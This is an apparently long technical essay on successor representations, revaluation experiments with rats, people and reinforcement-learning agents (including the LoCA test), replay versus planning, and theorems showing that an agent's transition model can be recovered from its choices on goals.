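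### Recomputing the table

An agent can also keep a single table and update it when something changes. Russek and colleagues proposed two ways to do this, as hypotheses about how brains evaluate actions.

In the first, SR-MB, the agent learns a one-step transition model and records how often it has taken each action in each state. Before a decision, it combines the two into the matrix P and calculates M = (I − γP)⁻¹, so a change in one transition reaches every row of M at once. But the record of past actions still reflects the old policy, so this agent also overlooks the second door in room 3. This limitation comes from the researchers' assumption that brain circuits predict states before reward information comes in. An ordinary planner with the same transition model could use the rewards to work out the best action in each state.

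The second variant, SR-Dyna, stores the transitions it has experienced and replays them between decisions, as Dyna does with hypothetical steps. Its table covers pairs of states and actions. For each replayed step from s to s′, it moves the row for that state and action towards one visit plus γ times the row for the action in s′ that is best under the current rewards. If the agent has tried the second door before, replaying the step from state 1 to room 3 puts 0.81 visits to end 6 into the row for right. Without enough time for replay, SR-Dyna falls back to an ordinary successor representation, which still adapts to new rewards, whereas Dyna falls back to model-free learning.

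### Planning around a default policy

In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) use a map of future events called the default representation. It still depends on one policy, but that policy is a fixed default and need not be the one the agent ends up following. A penalty for departing from the default makes the planning problem linear, so the agent can reuse the same map for new goals.

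The five-state environment shows the effect, if one ignores discounting. The probability of each action in state 1 is proportional to

(default probability) × exp(reward at the end / λ),

where λ sets the cost of departing from the default. If the default is a coin toss and λ = 1, the agent goes left 88% of the time. If the default goes right 99% of the time, the agent goes left only 7% of the time, although left has the higher reward. Lowering λ to 0.2 raises this to more than 99%. The agent thus replans without relearning its map, at the cost of a bias towards its default that Piray and Daw relate to habits.

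### How close this comes to a learned model

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) argues that what successor features can predict depends on the underlying features. Value-predictive features contain enough information to predict the values of one policy, while reward-predictive features contain enough to predict the expected rewards after any sequence of actions.

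In one example, an agent moves on a three-by-three grid and earns a reward for entering the right-hand column. Only the column matters, so a model with three states, one per column, predicts the rewards for every sequence of moves. Grouping states carelessly prevents such predictions. In a chain of three states with a reward only in the last, a model that merges the first two cannot predict when the reward will come.

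On this view, successor features that support only the values of particular policies are closer to model-free learning. Lehnert and Littman designed a version with reward-predictive features, called the linear successor feature model. They showed that learning it amounts to learning to predict future rewards, as a model-based agent does. These features can stay useful when transitions change. If every move in the grid started to fail half the time, the expected visits would be wrong, but the agent could keep the three columns and learn a new three-state model.

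### Recovering the transitions

With one feature for each state, the table contains all the information in a transition model. Inverting both sides of M = (I − γP)⁻¹ gives

P = (I − M⁻¹) / γ.

For the policy of always going left, the first row of M⁻¹ is (1, −0.9, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting it from (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and dividing by 0.9 gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so the agent moves from state 1 to state 2 with probability 1.

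This yields transitions only under the policy. For an agent that tosses a coin in state 1, the result is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which doesn't reveal which action leads to which room. If the table has a row for each action, an observer can go further. Write M_a for the expected visits when the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy, and P_a for the transition probabilities of that action. Then M_a = I + γ P_a M, and as Lehnert and Littman point out, rearranging gives

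P_a = (M_a − I) M⁻¹ / γ.

For the action right in room 1, subtracting the current visit from (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81) and dividing by 0.9 gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 0.9). This is the row of M for room 3, so moving right leads to room 3. In a random environment, the result would be an average of several rows, weighted by the transition probabilities. Only one set of weights fits, because M always has an inverse when γ is below 1.

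The model is recoverable, in that an outside observer can calculate it from the agent's table, although the agent never does. Compressed versions generally don't allow this. The successor features (0.81, 0) for left show that end 4 follows after two steps, but contain no information about the room in between. A forward-backward representation with a small d leaves many transition models possible for the same reason.

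### A table that matches no environment

The recovery also assumes that all the rows describe the same environment. Suppose rooms 2 and 3 swap exits, so that room 2 now leads to end 5 and room 3 to end 4. Someone places the agent in each room until it has learned the new exits, but it never starts from state 1. The temporal-difference rule changes only the rows of states the agent leaves, so the table becomes:

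| Row | Before the swap | After learning in the rooms |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, left | 1, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0.81, 0 |
| State 1, right | 1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81 | 1, 0, 0.9, 0, 0.81 |
| Room 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.9 |
| Room 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.9 | 0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0 |

An observer who applies the formula to left in state 1 again removes the current visit and divides by 0.9, which leaves (0, 1, 0, 0.9, 0). No row in the new table matches this. The only combination of rows that produces it has the weights

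(0, 1, 0, 0.9, −0.9).

The weight of 1 on room 2 is correct, since left still leads there. But the new row for room 2 has visits to end 5, while the old row for left has visits to end 4. To make up the difference, the calculation has to add 0.9 of a transition to end 4 and subtract 0.9 of a transition to end 5. The weights add up to 1, but one is negative, so they cannot be probabilities. Since the solution is unique, no transition model could have produced this table.

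The agent can still use the table to choose actions. It multiplies each row by the rewards and gets 8.1 for left and 6.48 for right, so it goes left. Its actual return is 6.48, while going right would now return 8.1. The table also gives the correct new values for the rooms, 7.2 for room 2 and 9 for room 3, but the agent doesn't use them when it compares left and right.

Walking left corrects the row for left, gradually if α is below 1. With α = 0.5, the first trip changes the row to (1, 0.9, 0, 0.405, 0.405) and the recovered weights to (0, 1, 0, 0.45, −0.45). The value of left falls towards 6.48, the outdated value of right, but never below it, so the agent keeps going left until it happens to try going right.

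Tables can also be inconsistent when nothing in the environment has changed. For example, an agent might start from a table of zeros with α = 1. After two trips to each side, its row for left is (1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0), but its row for room 2 already includes end 4. Inversion then gives the weights (0, 1, 0, −0.9, 0), which add up to only 0.1. After the third trip to each side, the rows are consistent and inversion gives the correct transitions. SR-MB avoids these mismatches because it calculates every row from the same one-step model.

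## What happens when rewards or transitions change

A revaluation test, such as swapping the rooms, changes the rewards or transitions in one place and lets the agent learn about the change there. It then checks whether the agent chooses differently elsewhere, without new experience of those other places. Almost any learning agent will adapt eventually if it can walk the whole route again. When it goes straight from the changed room back to the start, its first choice depends on whether it can connect the new information to what it already knew.

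### Latent learning

Psychologists ran experiments with a similar logic long before reinforcement learning existed. Around 1930, H. C. Blodgett and Edward Tolman let rats explore mazes that contained no food, and the rats showed no clear progress towards the goal box. When the experimenters put food there 3 to 11 days later, these rats had a significant advantage over rats that had not explored the maze beforehand, as Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) recount in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. Psychologists call this latent learning, and it shaped Tolman's theory that animals form a cognitive map of their surroundings.

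A model-free learner whose stored values start at zero gains nothing from exploring without rewards, because the values stay at zero. But an agent can learn either a transition model or a successor representation without rewards. Latent learning is therefore evidence against purely model-free learning, but it doesn't show whether the rats used a transition model or a successor representation. Changing the transitions can distinguish between these possibilities.

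### Two changes to the five-state environment

Suppose each agent has learned the original five-state environment and goes left. A researcher raises the reward at end 5 from 8 to 12, places each agent in room 3 until it has learned the new reward, and then returns it to state 1. Going right is now worth 9.72, more than the 8.1 for going left.

The model-based agent and the successor agent both correct their estimate of the reward and go right. The model-free agent learns that end 5 is worth 12 and room 3 is worth 10.8, but its stored value for going right in state 1 is still 6.48, so it goes left.

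A planner with the equal-probability model, in which left leads straight to end 4 or end 5, also goes left. It calculates the correct value for right, but the new reward also raises its estimate for left to 0.9 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 12) = 9.9.

The other test swaps the exits of rooms 2 and 3, which makes right the better choice. The agent then revisits only those rooms.

| Agent | End 5 rises to 12: left, right | Choice | Rooms swap exits: left, right | Choice |
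|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 8.1, 9.72 | Right | 6.48, 8.1 | Right |
| Successor representation | 8.1, 9.72 | Right | 8.1, 6.48 | Left |
| Model-free | 8.1, 6.48 | Left | 8.1, 6.48 | Left |
| Planner with the equal-probability model | 9.9, 9.72 | Left | 8.1, 8.1 | Tie |

Only the model-based agent switches after the swap. The equal-probability model skips the rooms when it predicts the result of going left, so the new exits don't affect that prediction. The value-equivalent model in which the agent never moves would fail both tests just as the model-free agent does, because nothing in it connects state 1 to the rooms or ends.

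A third kind of test, policy revaluation, changes a reward in a place the agent avoided under its old policy. The earlier example, in which a reward of 20 appeared behind a second door in room 3, was one such test. The successor agent failed it, while a model-based agent would pass.

### Two experiments with people

Ida Momennejad and colleagues tried these tests on people in two experiments published in 2017. In the first, 58 participants each played 20 short games. They watched two sequences of three pictures, one of which ended in a larger reward. Then they saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence again. In some games the two rewards had swapped places, in others each middle picture now led to the other sequence's final picture, and in control games nothing had changed. Finally, they rated which sequence's first picture led to more reward.

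Swapping the rewards or the transitions reverses the correct answer. A model-based learner should therefore change its rating equally after either swap, a model-free learner should not change its rating after either, and a successor learner should change its rating only after the rewards are swapped.

The participants changed their ratings after both swaps, but by 0.38 standard deviations more after the reward swap (t = 2.89). After the transition swap, they still changed their ratings by 1.19 standard deviations more than in the control games (t = 9.05), which a successor representation alone cannot explain. Momennejad and colleagues reproduced the results with a weighted mixture of successor and model-based values. The participants also answered more slowly after a transition swap, as one would expect if they did extra planning.

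A simpler explanation for the difference is that people might plan with a transition model but learn about new transitions more slowly than about new rewards. The second experiment tested this by adding a policy revaluation condition, in which participants have to learn only about a reward. A planner that is slow to learn transitions should therefore find this condition as easy as reward revaluation, while a successor learner should find it as hard as transition revaluation.

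The 88 participants moved a figure through a castle with six rooms. The odds that they switched their first choice were 2.2 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, and 1.9 times as high as after a policy revaluation. The transition and policy conditions did not differ significantly. This favors the successor account over slow transition learning. However, the odds of switching in both conditions were at least ten times those in the control games, so the participants must also have used some other method.

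That method need not involve a successor table. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, simulated the picture experiment with a model of episodic memory. The model stores every picture together with its outcome and a context, which is a running blend of recent pictures. To make a prediction, it averages the stored outcomes, giving more weight to memories that resemble the current situation. The researchers report that this is enough to reproduce the human results.

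### A larger study with a different result

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (October 2026), Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues found the same gap between reward and transition changes, but the opposite result for policy revaluation. They tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, to find out whether such drinkers rely more on successor representations, which might explain a subtle kind of habit.

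Participants moved through an environment with ten states and four possible paths. They first made 24 trips from the start, and had to take each path once in the first four. They then made nine trips that began partway through the environment, where they could discover a change. On five final trips from the start, they chose a path but did not see the outcome. Half the participants did this in a virtual bar, collecting drinks, and the others in a virtual apartment, collecting cash.

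The clearest results came from the 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment. The odds that they switched paths were about 1,190 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change. Odds ratios can make a difference look larger than it is, since a rise from a 1% to a 92% chance of switching gives a ratio of about 1,100. After a transition change, the drinkers switched no more often than in the control condition. This pattern matches a successor representation even better than the 2017 results did. But they also did about as well in policy revaluation, where an ordinary successor learner should have failed, as in reward revaluation.

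Musial and colleagues considered two explanations. One is the planner with slow transition learning, although the castle experiment had provided evidence against it. The other is a successor representation for a random policy. In the five-state environment with the second door, the table for this policy contains 0.405 expected visits to each of the two ends behind room 3. When the reward of 20 appears, the agent values going right at 0.405 × (8 + 20) = 11.34 and switches, because its table includes the door its own policy avoided. The four compulsory trips gave participants equal experience of every path, which could have encouraged them to learn such a table.

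The evidence slightly favours the random-policy table. A mix of that table and some model-free learning scored 125.8 on a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, while a mix of the slow-learning planner and model-free learning scored 130.9. Participants also responded faster after transition changes than after reward changes, the reverse of the 2017 result. Musial and colleagues take this as evidence against planning. But the paths would also still differ clearly for a planner that had hardly updated its transitions, so it might choose quickly too.

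The random-policy explanation also has problems. The researchers had not planned to test it, and four trips are too few to fill such a table with ordinary temporal-difference learning. They suggest that participants may first have built a one-step transition model and then calculated the table from it, which would mean that participants had both a model and a table. More trips after the change would help distinguish the explanations, because a slow planner would gradually learn the new transitions and choose correctly from the starting state, while a successor learner would not.

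The test was also less clear-cut than its design suggests. In simulations by Musial and colleagues, ordinary successor agents showed the predicted pattern on the task only if they discounted future rewards heavily. With weak discounting, they failed every kind of revaluation.

High-risk drinkers did not rely more on successor representations than low-risk drinkers. The setting mattered more than drinking risk. In the bar, the odds of switching were 8.6 times as high after a reward change as after a transition change, compared with 73 times in the apartment. In the fitted models, the smaller ratio in the bar is explained by more model-free choice there, in both groups.

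### Where the exploration ends

If rats use a successor representation, how they explore a maze without food should affect how quickly they later learn to find food there. In 1946, Karn and Porter let two groups of rats explore a maze without food for the same length of time. In one group, each visit ended when the rat reached the place where food would later be, while rats in the other group left the maze from any location. Both groups later learned the rewarded task faster than rats that had not explored, and the first group learned it fastest.

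Sutherland and Linggard found a similar effect in 1982 with rats that had to swim to an invisible platform. Rats that had been on the platform in its correct location found it quickly. Those that had been on it in a wrong location were at first slower than rats that had never seen the pool, but soon became faster.

Menezes and colleagues simulated these experiments with a neural network that learns successor features. The agents explored a 10×10 grid or a copy of Tolman's maze for 50 trials without rewards, then did 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration had ended at the future goal learned fastest. Their successor features already resembled those of a fully trained agent, particularly near the goal. A Dyna agent, included for comparison, learned about equally fast however it had explored.

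This supports the successor account, since the Dyna agent's transition model depends less on the policy that collected the data. But the match is only qualitative, and parts of it are weak. The successor agents learned the task properly only if the researchers also replayed steps from the goal to itself, which is unusual in reinforcement learning. The researchers justify this by pointing out that rats spend time confined in the goal box.

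In a 1933 experiment by Daub, one-way doors that kept rats from turning back helped those that hadn't explored beforehand so much that they did almost as well as those that had. The doors also helped the simulated agents, but agents without prior exploration took longer to catch up. Menezes and colleagues note that a successor representation cannot easily generate several routes and compare them, because it doesn't store which state comes next.

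These experiments are also less strict than a revaluation test. Once food appears, the animals walk the whole maze again, so the results depend on both what they already knew and how quickly they learn from new experience.

### The LoCA test for artificial agents

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test applies stricter conditions to artificial agents. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed it in *The LoCA Regret* for environments with two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. In the first phase, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2, and the agent trains until its values or model stop changing. In the second phase, the reward at T1 falls to 1, and the agent trains only in a small zone around T1, which it cannot leave without ending the episode. In the third phase, the agent can start an episode anywhere.

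During the third phase, the researchers regularly pause training, start the agent between the two ends, and record the fraction f of episodes in which it reaches T2 in time. The LoCA regret is

Σ_i (1 − f_i) Δ,

where Δ is the number of training steps between evaluations. An agent that heads for T2 from the beginning has a regret of 0. One that always fails for 1,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 1,000.

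In a 25×4 grid, the results were as follows, in thousands. Sarsa is a model-free method similar to Q-learning.

| Agent | Regret without the first two phases | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration on a learned model | 7.29 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states | 32.98 | 0 |
| Sarsa | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| 1-step model, weak planning | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| 2-step model, weak planning | 40.25 | 24.87 |
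| 5-step model, weak planning | 34.51 | 34.77 |

The agent in the second row had to cope with an irrelevant random feature. It learned the task from scratch about as slowly as Sarsa, so an ordinary learning curve would not have shown which one had a model. The LoCA test separates them because it starts only after the agents have learned the original task.

The last three agents predict where they will be one, two or five steps after an action. Beyond the first step, the prediction depends on the policy, and all three had learned their models while mostly heading for T1. A 5-step model therefore contains little information about how to get anywhere else. Agents with models that predicted further ahead learned a single task faster but adapted to the change more slowly. Even the 1-step agent had some regret, because it updated only the value of the state it was in. While it was confined near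 T1, it never updated the values elsewhere.

An ordinary successor representation should have the same difficulty as the 5-step model, even though only a reward changes. After training with a reward of 4 at T1, its table contains almost no expected visits to T2 from most of the grid. In this respect, the LoCA test resembles policy revaluation more than it resembles the change at end 5. An agent with successor features could do better if it had also stored a policy that goes to T2.

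Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero in a version of Mountain Car with one end state at the top of the hill and another at the bottom of the valley. The best of the six MuZero settings they report had a LoCA regret of 2.24 thousand, compared with 7.30 thousand for Sarsa, a model-free agent. The other settings ranged from 2.46 to 6.12 thousand. MuZero thus adapted faster than Sarsa, but less well than a planner with a good model should. Doubling the number of simulations per move from 50 to 100 made little difference.

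Distance may be one reason. The car needs about 80 to 120 steps to reach either end, but a search with 50 simulations can look at most 50 steps ahead. From the middle, the search therefore has to rely on the value network, which has not been trained on those states since the reward changed.

### Why agents with models fail

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) revised the test because the size of the regret was hard to interpret. The regret depended on details such as the time limit for reaching T2. It also measured how fast an agent relearns once it can go everywhere, which better exploration or a better representation can improve without any planning. In the revised version, an agent passes if it reaches nearly the best possible average return across the whole environment while still training only around T1.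 The test applies only to agents that learned the original task well.

Small differences in planning affected whether an agent passed the revised test. Wan and colleagues compared three simple model-based agents in a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed. It had a 1-step model and updated the values of randomly chosen states. An otherwise identical agent that updated only its current state failed, as did one with a 2-step model. After the change, the two failing agents earned less than Sarsa, which kept walking to T1 for a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing.

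Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, whose latent models are trained to predict future observations as well as rewards. PlaNet searches for good action sequences in its model, and DreamerV2 uses its model to generate experience for training a policy. The task was to move the tip of a two-part arm to one of two targets from images alone. Both agents failed, so a more detailed model than MuZero's was not enough.

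The problem here was the training data. Both agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience. With a large buffer, most samples from around T1 still had the old reward. If half of the samples are old, the average reward is 2.5, and T1 still looks better than T2. The old share has to fall below a third before the average drops below 2. Emptying the buffer when the reward changed let DreamerV2 predict the right reward at T1, but it then forgot the rewards elsewhere because it no longer had any data from there to train on.

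A simpler agent could avoid both problems. Wan and colleagues modified a version of Dyna that represents values and transitions as linear functions of many features. Only a few features are active in any state, so learning about one state hardly affects the predictions for distant ones. The original version failed the test because it planned from feature combinations that no real state has. The modified version planned from recently visited states and passed, even with random transitions, but a version with neural networks failed.

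### Forgetting only what is out of date

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) proposes a remedy for neural networks that modifies the replay buffer. An ordinary buffer discards its oldest samples first, regardless of which states they come from. The modified buffer discards an old sample only when enough newer ones from nearby states have arrived. After the change, the old rewards at T1 disappear while samples from the rest of the environment remain.

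The agent learns which states are nearby by first exploring at random and training a network to give similar vectors to states one action apart. In Mountain Car, a Dyna agent passed the test with about 30,000 samples stored in this buffer, but failed with an ordinary buffer of 4.5 million. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also passed the arm test with an adapted buffer. DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 1 at T1 with the adapted buffer, compared with about 2.5 with a large ordinary one.

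The agents' earlier failures therefore did not show that they could not plan with a correct model. But Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues changed only rewards, in environments that were easy to explore, and the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. If the transitions changed too, nearby states might become distant, and the agent would have to keep relearning which states are nearby. Longer tasks might also require better planning.

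*Changepoint-Aware World Models* (September 2026) addresses changes in transitions. It extends DreamerV3, a successor to DreamerV2, so that the agent monitors its prediction errors. When these errors indicate a change, the agent discards old experience, keeps its observation encoder, and refits its model to new data. This can help an agent that later revisits its whole environment. In a LoCA test, however, discarding old experience everywhere would risk the same forgetting that Wan and colleagues observed after emptying the buffer.

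*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (October 2026) concludes from the LoCA results that learning a model and searching with it does not guarantee that an agent can revise outdated predictions and keep the valid ones. The paper also notes that the test is narrow, with a single local reward change and episodes that always start afresh.

### Replay as an imitation of planning

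A Q-learning agent with no transition model can pass the LoCA test by replaying remembered steps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that passing requires an internal world model, which is true only if a store of past steps counts as one. In the five-state environment, suppose the agent learns that end 5 is now worth 12. It replays an old step from room 3 to end 5, which raises the value of room 3 to 10.8. It then replays an old step from state 1 to room 3, which raises the value of going right to 0.9 × 10.8 = 9.72. The agent now goes right, as if it had planned.

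The same procedure works when the rooms swap exits, if the agent discards the old steps out of the rooms. It replays the steps from state 1, which are still valid, and corrects the value of left to 6.48 and the value of right to 8.1. With a suitable learning rate and enough repetitions, replaying a fixed set of steps leads to the same action values as counting the transitions in that set and running value iteration on the resulting model. Passing either test therefore doesn't show which method an agent used.

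This applies to people and rats too. Russek and colleagues argue that choices that look model-based may come from computations much like those of model-free learning. Their successor agent with replay, SR-Dyna, can also adapt to changed transitions. Momennejad and colleagues mention replay as a possible reason their participants did better after transition changes than a pure successor learner should.

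Timing could help to distinguish replay from planning. An agent that plans when it has to choose needs no break after the change, but its choice may take longer. An agent that replays between choices can respond quickly to the change only if it has had time to replay the relevant steps. If an agent's choices at the start state improve after a pause without new experience, it must have done some of the computation before it had to choose. The pause alone wouldn't show whether the agent replayed remembered steps or generated new ones from a transition model, as Dyna does.

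## Working out transition probabilities from a policy

An observer who sees only an agent's choices may be unable to tell planning from replay. But if the agent is good at enough different tasks, its choices contain enough information to calculate the environment's transition probabilities. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this and gives a procedure for the calculation. The procedure works out the environment from a policy and its goals, whereas planning works out a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from an environment and a policy.

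The other methods described so far recover transitions from numbers inside the agent, either value functions for many rewards or a full table of expected visits. This procedure needs only the agent's actions, so it also works when the observer cannot read the agent's memory.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent must always see which state it is in and be able to get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. The five-state environment fails this last condition because the episode stops at the ends, but it would qualify if both ends led back to state 1.

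The agent receives a goal instead of a reward function, such as being in room 2 at the next step, or taking the action left in state 1 at some point in the future. A goal can also be a sequence of such subgoals, which the agent has to achieve in order, or a choice between several sequences. In an example from the paper, a robot has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

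The agent's action depends on the goal and on everything that has happened so far, and the agent does not randomize. It doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest achievable probability).

With δ = 0.1, an agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time at a goal that the best agent achieves 60% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal of depth n or less, although the proof uses only a small subset of those goals. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works or how it learned.

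### Finding where the choice flips

Suppose that both ends lead back to state 1 and that the action left is unreliable. It leads to room 2 with probability 0.7 and to room 3 otherwise. An observer who doesn't know this probability can offer the agent a goal with two options:

- Start with left. Then try left in state 1 20 times, reaching room 2 at most k times.
- Start with right. Then try left in state 1 20 times, reaching room 2 more than k times.

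The first action only signals which option the agent has picked, and does not count as one of the 20 trials.

Because the agent can always return to state 1 for the next trial and the goal has no time limit, the rest of the environment doesn't affect its best chance of success. The number of times the agent reaches room 2 follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a biased coin.

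| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.228 | 0.772 | Right |
| 13 | 0.392 | 0.608 | Right |
| 14 | 0.584 | 0.416 | Left |
| 15 | 0.762 | 0.238 | Left |

The observer raises k one step at a time and notes the first value, k\*, at which the agent starts with left. With N trials, the estimate of the probability is

P̂ = (k\* − ½) / N.

Here k\* is 14, so the estimate is 13.5 / 20 = 0.675. Twenty trials cannot give a much finer answer, because moving the flip by one changes the estimate by 0.05.

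The observer needs only the agent's first action for each k it asks about, so the agent never has to carry out any of these plans. By repeatedly halving the range, the observer can find the flip with about five questions. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

An imperfect agent may flip at the wrong value of k, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick the worse option only if that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That allows mistakes at k = 13 and k = 14, where the two options' chances of success are fairly close, but not at 12 or 15. The flip therefore comes at 13, 14 or 15, giving an estimate of 0.625, 0.675 or 0.725.

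### How large the error can be

For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, the error in each recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each trial adds two subgoals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the outcome, and the first action adds one more. A goal with N trials therefore has depth n = 2N + 1, which is 41 in the example.

The formula follows from the spread of the binomial distribution. The number of successes in N trials has a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)), and the flip can be at most 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the mean. Dividing by N turns this distance into an error in the probability. (This part of the proof uses k\*/N as the estimate, which would give exactly 0.7 in the example.)

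At P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.07 for an agent that never falls short of the optimum, and 0.1 for one with a failure rate of one half. It rises to 0.22 at a failure rate of 0.9, but increasing the depth to 1,001 brings it back to 0.07. So an observer can recover an accurate model even from the policy of an agent that does badly at long goals, as long as its failure rate stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

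The bound is less useful for rare events. At P = 0.01 and n = 101, it is 0.014, which is larger than P. With 50 trials, even a perfect agent would answer all the observer's questions as if the transition were impossible.

### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, ten agents for each amount. They also used a simpler version of the procedure, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures.

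| Steps of experience | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 50 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals made the recovered transition probabilities more accurate up to a point, after which the agent's lack of experience limited accuracy. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's premises and its bound did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities because the agents did well on average.

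However, these agents were model-based, since each estimated a transition model from its experience and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can work out an agent's model from its choices alone. It doesn't show how well the procedure works on agents without an explicit model, for which the evidence comes from the proof.

### Goals that concern only the next step

The bound is uninformative for agents that can only handle goals of depth 1. A second theorem in the same paper shows that no better proof could fix this. Even if an agent is optimal for every goal that it must achieve at the next step, its policy places no limits on any individual transition probability.

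An agent that pursues goals only for the next step needs to know only which action gives it the best chance. If it goes left when asked to be in room 2 at the next step, the observer learns only that left is at least as likely as right to lead there. Left might always lead there, or both actions might lead there one time in a thousand. The proof that the policy doesn't determine these probabilities uses environments in which all actions have the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

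One-step predictions of value reveal much more about transitions than choices do, because a prediction is a number and a choice is only a comparison. Grimm and colleagues showed that correct Bellman updates for all functions determine every transition probability. Counting goals get around the limitation of choices by letting the observer compare an unknown transition probability with a known threshold.

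### Randomized policies and average performance

An agent that randomizes could hide its preference. In the extreme case, it chooses between the two options by coin toss every time, which achieves at least half the best possible chance of success but reveals nothing to the observer. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that recovery still works if the failure rate is below one half. The observer looks for the point where the agent starts to favor the other option. The error still shrinks as 1/√N, but the bound is larger than for an agent that doesn't randomize.

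Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. A goal such as "at most 14 of 20" covers many possible sequences of successes and failures, and the two options in the example together cover more than a million. Agents that do not randomize need only be offered a choice between two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. The error then shrinks roughly as (log N)/N, faster than the original bound.

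The test with 20 states suggested that good average performance might be enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate over the observer's questions and also allows randomized policies. To estimate a transition probability, the observer adds up the agent's probabilities of picking "more than k" for all k from 0 to N, subtracts ½ and divides by N. For a perfect agent in the example, the sum is 14 and the estimate is again 0.675. With the weaker premise, the guarantee covers only the average error, so the estimates for individual transitions may be badly wrong.

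### Hidden states

Whether transition probabilities can be recovered when the agent can't see the full state depends on how the goals are stated. Cifuentes keeps goals about the true states, and the theorem still holds, surprisingly, even in environments where all states look the same. Because there is no time limit, an agent can complete the trials by moving at random until it happens to have taken the right action in the right state often enough, possibly without knowing it has achieved the goal. The only decision that matters is the first action, and the agent needs the transition probability to get it right.

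Goals about observations are more realistic, and they change the result. If all states look the same, every policy produces the same observations, so an optimal agent doesn't need to know anything about the transitions. Nayebi points out that, more generally, different hidden transitions can produce the same observable behavior. An agent with a low failure rate on these goals must instead have a memory that distinguishes between histories that lead to clearly different predictions about future observations.

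In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav also aim to recover the observable part. They assume that the observer can reset the environment and recreate a given history, and so can test the agent repeatedly from the same starting point. An agent that is optimal for a rich enough set of goals must then encode a model that predicts its observations. The resets can be imperfect. Accepting histories that leave the agent with roughly the same beliefs adds a small, bounded error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

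### Certifying one transition at a time

A low failure rate for every goal is a strong assumption. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no imperfect agent can keep its failure rate below a fixed limit at all depths, at least if its actions depend only on the goal and the current state. Suppose an agent is 90% as likely as the best agent to achieve some goal. If it has to achieve that goal seven times, returning to the start in between, it is at most 48% as likely as the best agent to succeed. Greater depth therefore improves the recovered model only if the failure rate on the observer's questions does not rise too quickly with depth.

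Their alternative is to test the agent on single transitions. The either-or goals resemble those in the original theorem, but they compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1. In the example, exactly 14 successes are more likely than exactly 15, and exactly 14 are also more likely than exactly 13, so the agent flips at r = 14. The estimate is (r + ½) / (N + 1) = 14.5 / 21 = 0.690. (The detailed algorithm in the paper's appendix uses an index that is lower by one and would give 0.643. This is probably a slip, since the error would exceed the paper's own bound.)

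For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ),

provided that δ is below one half. The table compares the three bounds for P = 0.5 and 50 trials, which corresponds to a depth of 101.

| Failure rate | Richens and colleagues | Cifuentes, randomized policies | Lu and colleagues, certified transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.112 | 0.010 |
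| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.121 | 0.044 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.178 | 0.549 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | No bound | No bound |

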